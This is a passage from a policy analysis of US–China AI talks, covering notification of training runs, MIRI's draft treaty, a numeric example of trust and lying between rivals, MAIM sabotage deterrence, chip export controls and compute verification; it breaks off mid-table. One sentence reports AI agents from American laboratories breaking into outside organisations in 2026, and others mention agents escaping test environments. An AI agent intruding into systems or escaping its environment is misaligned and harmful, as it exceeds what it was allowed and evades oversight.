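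Schmidt's proposal concerns planned training runs. Such a rule needs a size threshold above which notice is compulsory, and the right threshold keeps changing. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between three and 60 every year. If the two governments set the threshold at the size of run that worries them today, then two years later an equally capable model would need a run one-ninth as large on the lowest estimate, or 1/3,600 as large on the highest. The governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would bring more companies and more harmless projects under the rule.

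Test results come closer to showing what a finished model can do, which is what a rival wants to know. The exchange Bessent described covers testing methods but not results. A government could share results to show that a model was weaker than its rival feared. But Barnett warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities, and that researchers can't yet reliably translate scores into a level of risk. The government sharing the results also chooses which tests to report and how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, so a low score may only mean that the testers made little effort.

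A rival would probably learn most from notices about models that companies use internally but have not released. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially speed up AI research, because it may help to build a far more dangerous successor. A company could use such a model internally for months, and a foreign government that watched only public releases would miss it. Satellites wouldn't help much either, because although a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, Barnett notes that it can run on only a few afterwards. A useful notice might say which company is using an unreleased model, since when, for what kind of research, and how much the model does without supervision. A government's announcement that a company had deleted a dangerous model would be less useful, because models are easy to copy and nobody can prove that the last copy is gone.

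Neither government can report any of this unless it knows about it. Barnett wants to require companies to report their models' capabilities, incidents and chip stocks to their own governments, and to protect employees who reveal concealed risks. He also suggests outside audits, interviews with staff, and permanent inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. Without such measures, he warns, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. In that case, Washington could unknowingly give Beijing false reassurance.

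### The first stages of MIRI's path

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes such notices in a longer process that ends with a halt to superintelligence. Its appendix presents six stages of this process as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

Stage One starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders. They would rule out certain uses of AI, which the draft does not specify, and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and election systems. Both governments would begin to track AI chips and research, publish limited figures, and fund early work on verification.

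In Stage Two, the two governments would set up secure channels between senior officials and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would describe each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of the data centres. They would leave out the algorithms and the model's weights, the numbers needed to copy it. The governments would also notify each other before major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds, but they would not limit training until Stage Three.

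The US–China talks have not followed this order. By the end of 2026 the two governments had agreed on a channel, which belongs to Stage Two, but had not made the Stage One promise about cyberattacks. This may be because each government can use a channel when it likes, while the promise would restrict operations that its cyber forces may want to keep available. The draft also lists steps governments could take immediately without a treaty, such as sharing the locations of large data centres and not building secret ones.

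The draft does not specify a threshold or a number of days for the notices, or whether "deployment" would include a company's private use of a model. Yearly reports also look too infrequent. If Chinese models trail American ones by six to nine months, the gap could close between two reports. Notices of individual training runs would partly make up for this, but they would miss progress that did not come from large runs.

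One procedure in the agreement itself, which would take effect only in Stage Four, would be useful much earlier. A government worried about another's activities can ask about them, and the other must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and explain within five days. The drafters borrowed the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and they suspect that even five may be too many for AI. With a similar rule, a government that saw unexplained activity at a data centre could request an explanation instead of guessing.

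### What a rival's word is worth

Until governments can verify each other's notices, they would have to decide how far to believe them. The example below uses invented numbers to show what that decision depends on.

Suppose Country A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Country B is close to a decisive lead in AI, and will sabotage B's project if that chance is above 20 per cent. This threshold would make sense if A expected sabotage to work and thought B's dominance would be five times as bad as the consequences of sabotage. A one-in-five chance of B's dominance would then be as bad as the certain consequences of sabotage. At 30 per cent, A sabotages the project, although B is probably not close to a decisive lead.

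Now B can send the message "We are not close." Of the rivals that are not close, 95 per cent send it, and the rest stay silent out of secrecy or disorganization. A share *q* of the rivals that are close lie and send it too.

In 1,000 such situations, B is close in 300 and not close in 700. If *q* is 20 per cent, A receives 665 true messages and 60 lies. After a message, A puts the chance that B is close at about 8 per cent and holds back. If *q* is 90 per cent, A receives 270 lies and the same 665 true messages. A still puts the chance at about 29 per cent, and attacks as it would have if B had said nothing. In general, the chance A assigns after a message is 0.3*q* divided by (0.3*q* + 0.665), which equals 20 per cent when *q* is about 55 per cent.

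| Share of close rivals that lie (*q*) | A's belief after the message | What A does after the message | A's belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | Holds back | 87% |
| 55% | 20% | Could go either way | 79% |
| 90% | 29% | Attacks | 46% |

The message can be valuable even though some rivals lie. Without messages, A attacks in all 1,000 cases, including the 700 in which B is harmless. With messages, when *q* is 20 per cent, A attacks in 275 cases, and B is harmless in only 35 of them. But A also leaves alone 60 rivals that lied and were close, and a cautious general might find that risk too great.

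The last column shows why notices can also be dangerous. Once A expects a message, silence becomes alarming. When *q* is 20 per cent, silence raises A's belief from 30 to about 87 per cent. The 35 harmless rivals that A still attacks failed to send the message, perhaps because an official was late or a company had told nobody. A notification agreement would therefore need a way to ask about a missing notice before anyone drew conclusions from it.

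The example treats *q* as fixed, but B chooses whether to lie, and a rival close to a decisive lead has the most to gain from lying. More such rivals will lie as long as lying protects them. Once *q* passes 55 per cent, the message no longer protects anyone, including honest rivals. Even an imperfect check could prevent this. If *q* is 90 per cent but A catches half the lies and never accuses an honest sender, only 135 of the 800 messages that pass the check are false. A's belief falls to about 17 per cent, so A holds back.

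### When honesty provokes an attack

In this example, a rival that is close to a decisive lead and refuses to lie does worst, because A attacks whether the rival stays silent or admits the truth. Better information makes this attack more likely, because A is now nearly certain that the rival is close to the lead it feared.

Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AGI would let a state disarm a nuclear power, is better known for explaining why states fight wars that leave both worse off than a deal would have. One of his reasons is that each side knows things the other doesn't and has a motive to misrepresent them. Notices are meant to ease that problem. Another reason is that states cannot bind themselves. A country about to become much stronger may promise not to exploit its strength, but nobody will be able to hold it to that promise later. The weaker country may therefore prefer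 to fight now, while it still can, even if it knows all the facts. In the example, an honest admission by B gives A all the information it needs, but A still has no way to hold B to its promises.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it easily could. They consider a future in which American AI could give the United States a decisive advantage, or in which rivals believe that it could. They don't propose advance notice of training runs, but they address what a country would do with a lead in AI, which such notice would not cover.

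States usually prove their sincerity by doing something that an insincere state would refuse to do. Patell and Guest argue that spending money in advance does not prove a country's restraint. A country that secretly plans to dominate its rivals has even more to gain from avoiding an attack than a restrained one does, so it would spend the money too. A country can also make a public promise, which would damage its reputation if broken. But a country that had become dominant might no longer care what others thought of it, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival. Intentions can also change when new leaders take office or the current ones are tempted by power.

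They therefore look for commitments that would bind the United States later. It could place valuable assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word. American developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their models' behavior specifications, so that a model would refuse to help even its owners overthrow a foreign government. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would have to be confident that Washington had no secret model without the restriction. The escrow might also fail, because the assets would have to be worth more to the United States than dominance.

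Patell and Guest expect less from diplomacy, because a government can easily give private assurances it doesn't mean. Still, they think that regular talks would give some evidence of a government's intentions, and that repeated reassurance would help when the worry is that those intentions might change. Talks would also let Washington find out whether its rivals believed it and whether they were considering an attack. The SI Dialogue could serve these purposes without an agreement on notices.

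A rival may doubt that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States is near one, or that it would use one to destroy other governments, and each doubt gives the rival more reason to hold back. To illustrate the last doubt with the same invented numbers, suppose A fears only a rival that is both close to a decisive lead and willing to use it against A. If silence raises A's belief that the rival is close to 87 per cent, A would still hold back if it put the chance of hostile use below about 23 per cent. Chinese leaders would need a rather generous view of Washington to choose a figure that low. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an article for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that the United States has sometimes sought to change governments that challenged its core interests, and he doubts that it could bind itself convincingly.

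Fear can also lead a country to race instead of attack. Whether notices would discourage a race depends on what each country wants most. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so learning that the other has stopped gives it no reason to stop too. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each state most prefers that both hold back and races only because it expects the other to. They reason that a technology powerful enough to defeat any military would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control. On their account, believable information that the other is holding back could stop a race. This requires both governments to take loss of control seriously, and American participants in the Geneva talks thought the Chinese delegates did not.

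### MAIM and the threat of sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025, relies on fear of sabotage instead of promises. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the doctrine against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They restate it partly as a prediction that capable states will threaten sabotage when a rival's AI project seems to endanger their survival, and present stabilizing measures as the way to manage that impulse. Patell and Guest quote their view that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. If that is right, Fearon's problem has no diplomatic solution, and the safest arrangement is one in which nobody gets far enough ahead to need to make a promise.

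Transparency has a narrow but important purpose in MAIM. If a rival can see enough of a data centre to know that it serves ordinary customers, the rival has no reason to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. Schmidt's no-surprise rule would make sabotage by mistake less likely too.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, all of which must be true for MAIM to hold, and puts a rough probability on each. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would respond with sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months. He gives another 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied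 together, these come to about 25 per cent. The result depends heavily on his guesses, since 80 per cent for each claim would give 51 per cent and 50 per cent for each would give about 13.

### Whether rivals can see enough

MAIM's critics say a country can't base a threat on progress it can't see. AI Frontiers argues that chips, compute and data centres, which outsiders can partly track, are unreliable signs of how capable a rival's models are. A stockpile of advanced chips may be for a national cloud service, and a better algorithm may need no new construction. DeepSeek's R1 model cost far less to develop than leading American models, and senior American officials said it surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts too short for intelligence services to follow, and it happens at many companies and sites at once.

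Spying is a poor remedy, because an agent who learns how far a laboratory has got can also steal its findings. MAIM depends on rivals describing their AI projects truthfully, but the threat of sabotage gives them good reason to understate their progress, especially those furthest ahead. In the invented example, this threat raises *q*.

The threat also lacks a clear trigger. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* tests the doctrine against established conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a believable threat to respond if someone crosses it. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where everyone knows what a nuclear attack is. It is harder to say which training run or internal use of a model amounts to a bid for dominance. Delaney adds that the United States could expand its computing power in small steps, so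 that China never saw one large enough to justify an attack.

Delaney collects answers to these objections, some of them from Hendrycks and Khoja. China has strong reasons to watch American AI closely, and American companies probably can't keep its spies out. If AI progress speeds up over months or years, rivals will have time to notice. A threat can also deter without a precise red line. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft or drones, but it is more careful than it would be if it knew that none ever would. A country would probably begin with a cyberattack or minor sabotage, which would show its rival where the line was while both could still negotiate.

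The comparison with Russian drones answers the complaint about red lines better than the complaint about observation. NATO can keep its threat vague because it can detect the drones by radar. If China is vague about its red line and also unsure what an American laboratory has built, it may attack something harmless, and Washington may never work out what it did wrong. The argument about timing is stronger, but it holds only if AI improves neither too fast nor too slowly. Delaney concedes that very fast progress might catch China unawares, while very slow progress might never produce a decisive lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge part of the difficulty and suggest that AI may one day help with verification. AI Frontiers replies that those tools don't yet exist and may arrive too late.

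MIRI criticizes MAIM, but its own draft agreement also allows sabotage. As a last resort, a member could launch cyberattacks or military strikes against a country that was building superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the attacker would have to explain publicly what it had hit and when it would stop. Unlike MAIM, the draft would set the red line in a text that everyone had signed, with inspections to show who had crossed it. Countries that could agree on such a text would already have overcome much of the mistrust that MAIM assumes.

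### Restraint and resilience instead

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, rather than threaten sabotage. He and two colleagues had already criticized MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other so anxiously that misperception became very likely.

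Mazarr doesn't find the threat believable. He argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards. Nuclear peace depended on each side being able to strike back, so that attacking first achieved nothing, whereas MAIM depends on a constant readiness to strike first.

His alternative follows from a different forecast. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and through many small steps, with large gains in some fields and slow ones in others, such as biology, where people still have to test discoveries. There would then be no single moment when one country could disarm the other, and no good moment to attack. He worries more about a growing number of separate dangers, including terrorists who use AI to make a pathogen and models that cause harm on their own. The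 incidents of 2026 look more like these dangers than like an attempt to gain dominance. But he accepts that a single dramatic threshold, or just a widespread belief in one, could change how both governments behave.

Mazarr calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium". It combines the promises of restraint with public assurances and cooperation against dangers that both countries fear. The United States would also learn as much as possible about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and keep investing so that it never fell far behind. The most important part is resilience, by which he means protecting AI facilities and the rest of society well enough that an attack would gain little. That includes better cybersecurity, stronger infrastructure, and the ability to keep working after a failure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller,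 2026) makes a similar case for a more resilient AI industry, drawing on the developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable.

In the invented example, resilience can prevent sabotage even when a message would not. Suppose B protects its data centres so well that sabotage works only half the time. Sabotage then brings A half the expected benefit with the same downsides, so A's threshold rises from 20 to 40 per cent. At a belief of 30 per cent, A now holds back, even if B has said nothing and A would not have believed a message. Protection also has limits, since a belief of 87 per cent is still far above the new threshold.

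Some of Mazarr's measures would make notices harder to send. He wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, and also to learn as much as it can about China's. If both countries did this, each would be trying to find what the other was hiding. Hiding sites would also be hard to combine with the lists of data centre sites that Barnett and MIRI propose. However, backup facilities and stronger defences don't have to be secret, so two governments could protect their sites in those ways and still send notices. These could give the company, the date and the approximate size of a training run, but not the building, much as the 1988 missile notices give only a broad area of sea for a submarine launch.

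## Export controls and the case against talks

Notices and stronger defences would help two rivals cope with each other's progress, but the United States is also trying to slow China's progress by restricting its access to advanced AI chips. The dispute over these restrictions took over the Geneva talks in 2024 and returned in November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It is the best test so far of whether two countries can discuss safety while one tries to slow the other down.

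### Licensed chips that mostly stayed outside China

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would let the American chip designer Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful processor for training and running AI models, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to judge each export licence application separately, having normally refused them before, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia could ship to China at most half the number it shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The chips also had to pass independent tests in the United States, where they faced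 a 25 per cent tariff.

Chinese companies received few Nvidia H200 chips at first. In May, *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Washington had cleared about ten firms to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but that Nvidia had delivered none. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under Chinese import licences. Most of each company's allowance still had to stay outside the mainland.

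Nvidia's sales to China of licensed chips from the H200 family then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping them and had no plans to resume, but gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

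By late 2026 Beijing was blocking these chips at least as much as Washington was. American officials say China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) puts more weight on the licence terms. It says that giving Washington a share of the revenue would mean accepting its authority over the supply chain, and that the tests on American soil raised fears of tampering or backdoors. It also says that Chinese chips made up more than 41 per cent of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025. Both explanations are plausible for a government that wants its companies to have more computing power without depending on its rival.

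### The rule of 16 November

Chinese companies can use chips they don't own by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department's new rule restricts this by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to a large amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H200s. A frontier model may need at least 10,000 chips to train, so the limit is far below what a leading Chinese developer would want.

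Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 2,000 H200s to a laboratory in Hangzhou. Its operator can't avoid the rule by renting through an intermediary or by spreading the work over four linked sites, because the rule covers intermediaries and counts the sites' capacity together. If the chips were in Malaysia before the laboratory became a customer, the operator needs a licence for the new use. An operator that served the laboratory before the rule took effect has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. It also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of smuggling to China.

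The stated purpose of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is to "undermine the ability" of companies from China and other countries of concern to train advanced models with American chips. The military justification is that such models could help develop weapons or support cyberattacks, espionage and disinformation. But the rule applies to every company with headquarters in China, whatever it is building. Officials will judge applications case by case, so the effect depends on how many they approve.

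The Treasury Department, which leads the AI talks with China, wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this unusual credit as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. The firm also notes that the Commerce Department used to say its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had asked Congress for a law to change that. A data centre company might therefore challenge the rule in court.

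### Did the rule stop the talks?

China objected strongly at first. On 17 November its commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion.

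The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Xi did not cancel his meeting with Trump that day, and said that the two countries should constructively manage any disagreements they could not resolve at once. China's summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. The next day Bessent announced the understanding on human involvement in military decisions, as AsiaOne reported. The two presidents could therefore discuss the dangers of AI in the same week that the United States tightened its controls.

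In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks that Beijing blames the new curbs on divisions within the American administration and sees good relations with Trump as its best hope of stopping more. Chen Hong of East China Normal University also saw domestic pressure and rivalry between departments behind the rule, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. If they are right, the talks survived because Xi could separate the president from the policy, which would be much harder with a president who personally defended the controls.

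The Shenzhen meeting was also an easy test. China was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders and had strong reasons not to snub a guest. Talks between officials are much easier to cancel, and there is no public record of the round planned for 27 November. Beijing also had time left to bargain, because the 90 days run past both the G20 summit in December and the end of the tariff truce in January.

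### Keeping a lead, or starting with shared risks

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, wants tighter controls and safety talks at the same time. According to a summary of his argument by the news site Domino Theory, he thinks China sees Washington's wish for talks as a chance to win concessions and close the gap in AI. He argues that the United States should extend its lead as far as possible, so that it has time to write the AI rules it thinks best and can press China to adopt them. He wants the talks to lead to agreements that constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's.

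Anthropic has made a related argument about companies. If Chinese models catch up, it says, developers in both countries will spend less time on safety before releasing products, and both governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the controls hold back, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But whether the argument is sound doesn't depend on who makes it, and it gives people who worry about AI risk a reason to support the controls.

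But this argument is incomplete, because American companies also race each other. The AI agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026 came from American laboratories while the United States was ahead. A larger lead over China would remove only one source of pressure, and Trump has treated the existing lead as a reason not to slow down.

Falling further behind also seems unlikely to make China more willing to accept limits. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, observes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and he thinks AI is similar. McGuire himself suspects that the September summit's modest results are close to the most the relationship allows. His views are consistent if a longer American lead would eventually change what Beijing accepts, but there is little evidence yet that it would.

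MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, reject McGuire's aim of mutual constraints and don't think the talks should be a negotiation. They want specialists from both governments to meet often and compare how they test for a few urgent dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Each government would then decide for itself what to do. They see the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model because the two countries' decisions to keep humans in control didn't depend on each other, and the presidents only had to agree on when and how to announce them.

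MacCarthy and Schonander agree with McGuire that chip controls should be kept out of the safety talks, and McGuire doesn't think tighter controls would prevent cooperation on safety. Their disagreement with McGuire is about whether the talks should try to limit China's AI. MacCarthy and Schonander think Beijing would see any such attempt as a way to hold back its companies, especially if Washington demanded restrictions on the open models that nearly all Chinese developers release. McGuire could reply that the dangers they list get worse as models improve, so two governments that only compare tests may understand those dangers accurately without reducing them.

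Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment responds that most of the reduction in AI risk has to happen at home. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country should make its own systems safer for its own security, whatever the other does. Contact would help both build better safeguards and learn how the other tests and regulates its models. Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from China's system of mandatory registration and testing, though not from its censorship. He treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that his approach may not be enough.

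If Beijing came to the talks and promised nothing, McGuire's plan would have failed, but Sheehan's would still call for American developers to test their models. The weakness of Sheehan's plan is that a government may do less about safety at home if it believes caution will make it lose the race. He expects information about the other side's safeguards to ease that fear, which it might if the safeguards turned out to be better than expected.

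### Chinese criticism of both governments

Xiao, the Tsinghua researcher, sees a contradiction in Washington's position. American officials say they want to discuss the shared risks of frontier AI, but they also treat China's progress in it as a threat and answer it with sanctions and export controls. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July, for example, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI companies. The November rule, which came out after she wrote, supports her description, because its stated purpose is to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models.

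An American official could answer that Washington can sincerely want Chinese developers both to test their models carefully and to have fewer chips. But Chinese officials can't easily tell which aim a given proposal serves. A limit on the size of training runs would reduce some dangers and would also protect the American lead. A shared test for whether a model can help design a pathogen would protect that lead much less, so it should be easier for China to accept.

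Xiao also criticizes her own government. Beijing has asked for serious technical discussions, but when she wrote in September it had not said publicly what it wanted from them, and had left the Americans to shape most of the agenda. The closest thing to a Chinese agenda was a post by China Central Television, discussed by the Center for American Progress, that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for talks. The conditions were that the two sides separate real security threats from technological competition, and that Washington apply any rules to its own companies too, with outside audits of firms such as Anthropic.

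The think tank argues that the second condition was already largely met. By September the American government had restricted the release of several American models but left Chinese open models alone. The first condition is harder to meet, because the two governments would have to agree on a definition, and either could stretch it. Beijing could call every chip control mere competition, and Washington could call every powerful Chinese model a security threat.

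Xiao asks governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. Washington did the opposite in November. The scholars at Fudan go further, calling chips the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. Beijing would also do badly on this test, because it was holding up H200 chips that Washington had agreed to sell.

### What experienced negotiators think is possible

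Before the September summit, Kimmel polled 13 people for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial talks on it. Kimmel took twelve possible topics for a government dialogue from a research paper and news coverage, and asked the group to score each from 1 to 5 on feasibility and on value. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress, and value meant how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

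Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials were much more doubtful that it would work. They gave only two of the twelve topics a better than even chance of productive talks. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and thought the topics were more urgent. Kimmel singles out five of the topics.

| Topic | Better than even chance, according to former officials | Among the highest scores for feasibility and value combined |
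|---|---|---|
| AI that helps to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | No | Yes |
| Biosecurity controls on models | No | Yes |
| Misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors | No | Yes |
| Nuclear risk | Yes | Yes |
| Using new models to repair flaws in open-source software | Yes | No |

The other seven topics did not make either list. The topics in the first three rows fit what Bessent has said he wants to discuss. They must be there because they were rated valuable or because the AI safety group was optimistic about them, since the former officials did not rate any of them as likely to succeed. Nuclear risk was the only topic rated highly for both value and likelihood of success, and the only one on which the two presidents had already made a statement.

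Thirteen people whom Kimmel found through his own contacts and referrals can't represent everyone with experience of such talks, and all the former officials were American. Still, it is informative that the people who had negotiated with Beijing professionally expected the least from it. They may be wiser, or they may be judging AI by older disputes in which China had less to fear from an accident.

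### Sharing safety methods can also help a rival's AI

The case against talks is strongest where safety and capability overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that makes chatbots follow instructions, came partly out of safety research but also made chatbots much better products. Sheehan accepts that testing for a dangerous ability can be close to building it. He would weigh how much each technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. If a method made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he thinks the United States should want even its adversaries to use it. Where the details are too risky to share, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

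Nobody can measure safety and capability precisely enough to apply those percentages, so officials would have to rely on judgment. But some cases are fairly clear. A method for stopping an agent from leaving its test environment mostly protects other people from the agent, while a list of software flaws found by a model gives the receiver something to attack.

The Center for American Progress wants the two countries to publish their research on alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend) and on keeping models under control. It sees advantages for the United States even if China publishes nothing in return. Americans are safer if Chinese models are less likely to escape control, and better methods could spread with China's open models. The think tank would not extend this sharing to other technology. MacCarthy and Schonander similarly rule out giving Chinese institutions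 access to the most capable American models, even for defence. Keeping to such limits would answer most but not all of this objection, because a developer that can control its models better can also trust them with more work.

### Chips as the price of talks

Critics also fear that China will offer to discuss safety in return for chips. Sheehan would refuse such a deal, and he thinks Washington should walk away if Chinese officials only want to bargain. He argues that making AI safe takes sustained effort, which a government won't make as a half-hearted favour to another country.

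Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider trading its export controls for a safety pact. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and argues that they failed to prevent China from building powerful AI. The trade would at least give Beijing a concrete reason to agree. But China would keep and use the chips even if it later abandoned the pact, and Washington would have trouble telling whether it had done so. Offering H200 chips may also achieve little, since Beijing has held back hundreds of thousands of them. Chinese negotiators would probably be more interested in access to overseas data centres or newer chips.

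Talks could also delay controls without any explicit bargain. According to Kimmel, American hawks think long negotiations suit China because they postpone changes it dislikes. Xiao's request that no new restrictions be imposed just before a round of talks could have this effect. The two presidents met so often in 2026 that officials who avoided the period before every meeting would have had few weeks left to act. The November rule is evidence that the meetings did not stop the American government from acting. By contrast, Paul Triolo, the technology policy adviser, thinks a strategy that publicly attributes Chinese progress to loopholes and theft will make technical talks on safety harder.

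### False comfort

A friendly dialogue could also persuade Americans that China is more careful than it is. Kimmel notes that either government may want talks mainly to look responsible, or to have something to announce after a summit. The two sides may use the same words for different things. When Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean that AI should be safe for users, or that China should control the technology and protect it from foreign threats. The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking had a similar weakness, because neither government trusted the other to judge a hacker's intent.

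Sheehan replies that talks don't have to rest on trust. If Chinese officials say they take a danger seriously, the Americans shouldn't simply believe them. But he thinks several hours of questions often show whether the other side has thought hard about the danger and worked on safeguards. American specialists could ask how a test works, what happened when a model failed it, and who had the power to delay the release. Someone who has never run such a test would find it hard to improvise the answers.

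The Americans would learn from this whether their counterparts are competent, but much less about whether they are honest. A government that understands a danger can still decide to run the risk, or hide a project from its own delegates. Good answers would therefore be a poor reason to relax safeguards at home or loosen the chip controls. There is little sign so far that the talks have made Washington relax, since it tightened the controls in November, six months after the two presidents agreed to the dialogue.

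Without talks, officials still make assumptions about China. In September 2026 Bessent said that the United States could not pause AI development "because the Chinese won't pause". He may well have been right, but that belief was already shaping American policy, and the two governments had not held official talks on AI risk for more than two years.

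## Why commitments on AI are hard to verify

The United States and China could promise to notify each other before starting any AI training run above 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). This should be one of the easier promises to make, because it doesn't limit what anyone may build. But neither government could check it with much confidence today, and an unverified notice may not reassure a rival.

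Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes 10²⁶ operations as a standard threshold for extra government scrutiny. Governments count operations because they often learn what a model can do only after a company has trained it, or even released it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that frontier developers need large amounts of compute, and that outsiders can detect its use on that scale. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the American, European and British approaches have all relied on figures that companies report about themselves, without an independent technical check.

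### How many chips the run needs

A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so this estimate assumes that they average 40 per cent of that speed. One chip then performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 29,000 chips. Including its share of the power for servers and cooling, each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, which brings the total to about 40 megawatts.

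Other reasonable assumptions give somewhat lower figures. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumes 50 per cent utilisation in its cost estimates, which would reduce the number to about 23,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assumes about one kilowatt per chip, so those chips would draw 23 megawatts. A longer run lowers the figures more. A developer who could wait a year instead of 100 days would need only about 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts.

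Better training methods would further reduce the computation the project needs. The table shows how many operations a developer would need after two years to match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, using the range of yearly gains that Barnett cites, from threefold to 60-fold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | Chips, for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
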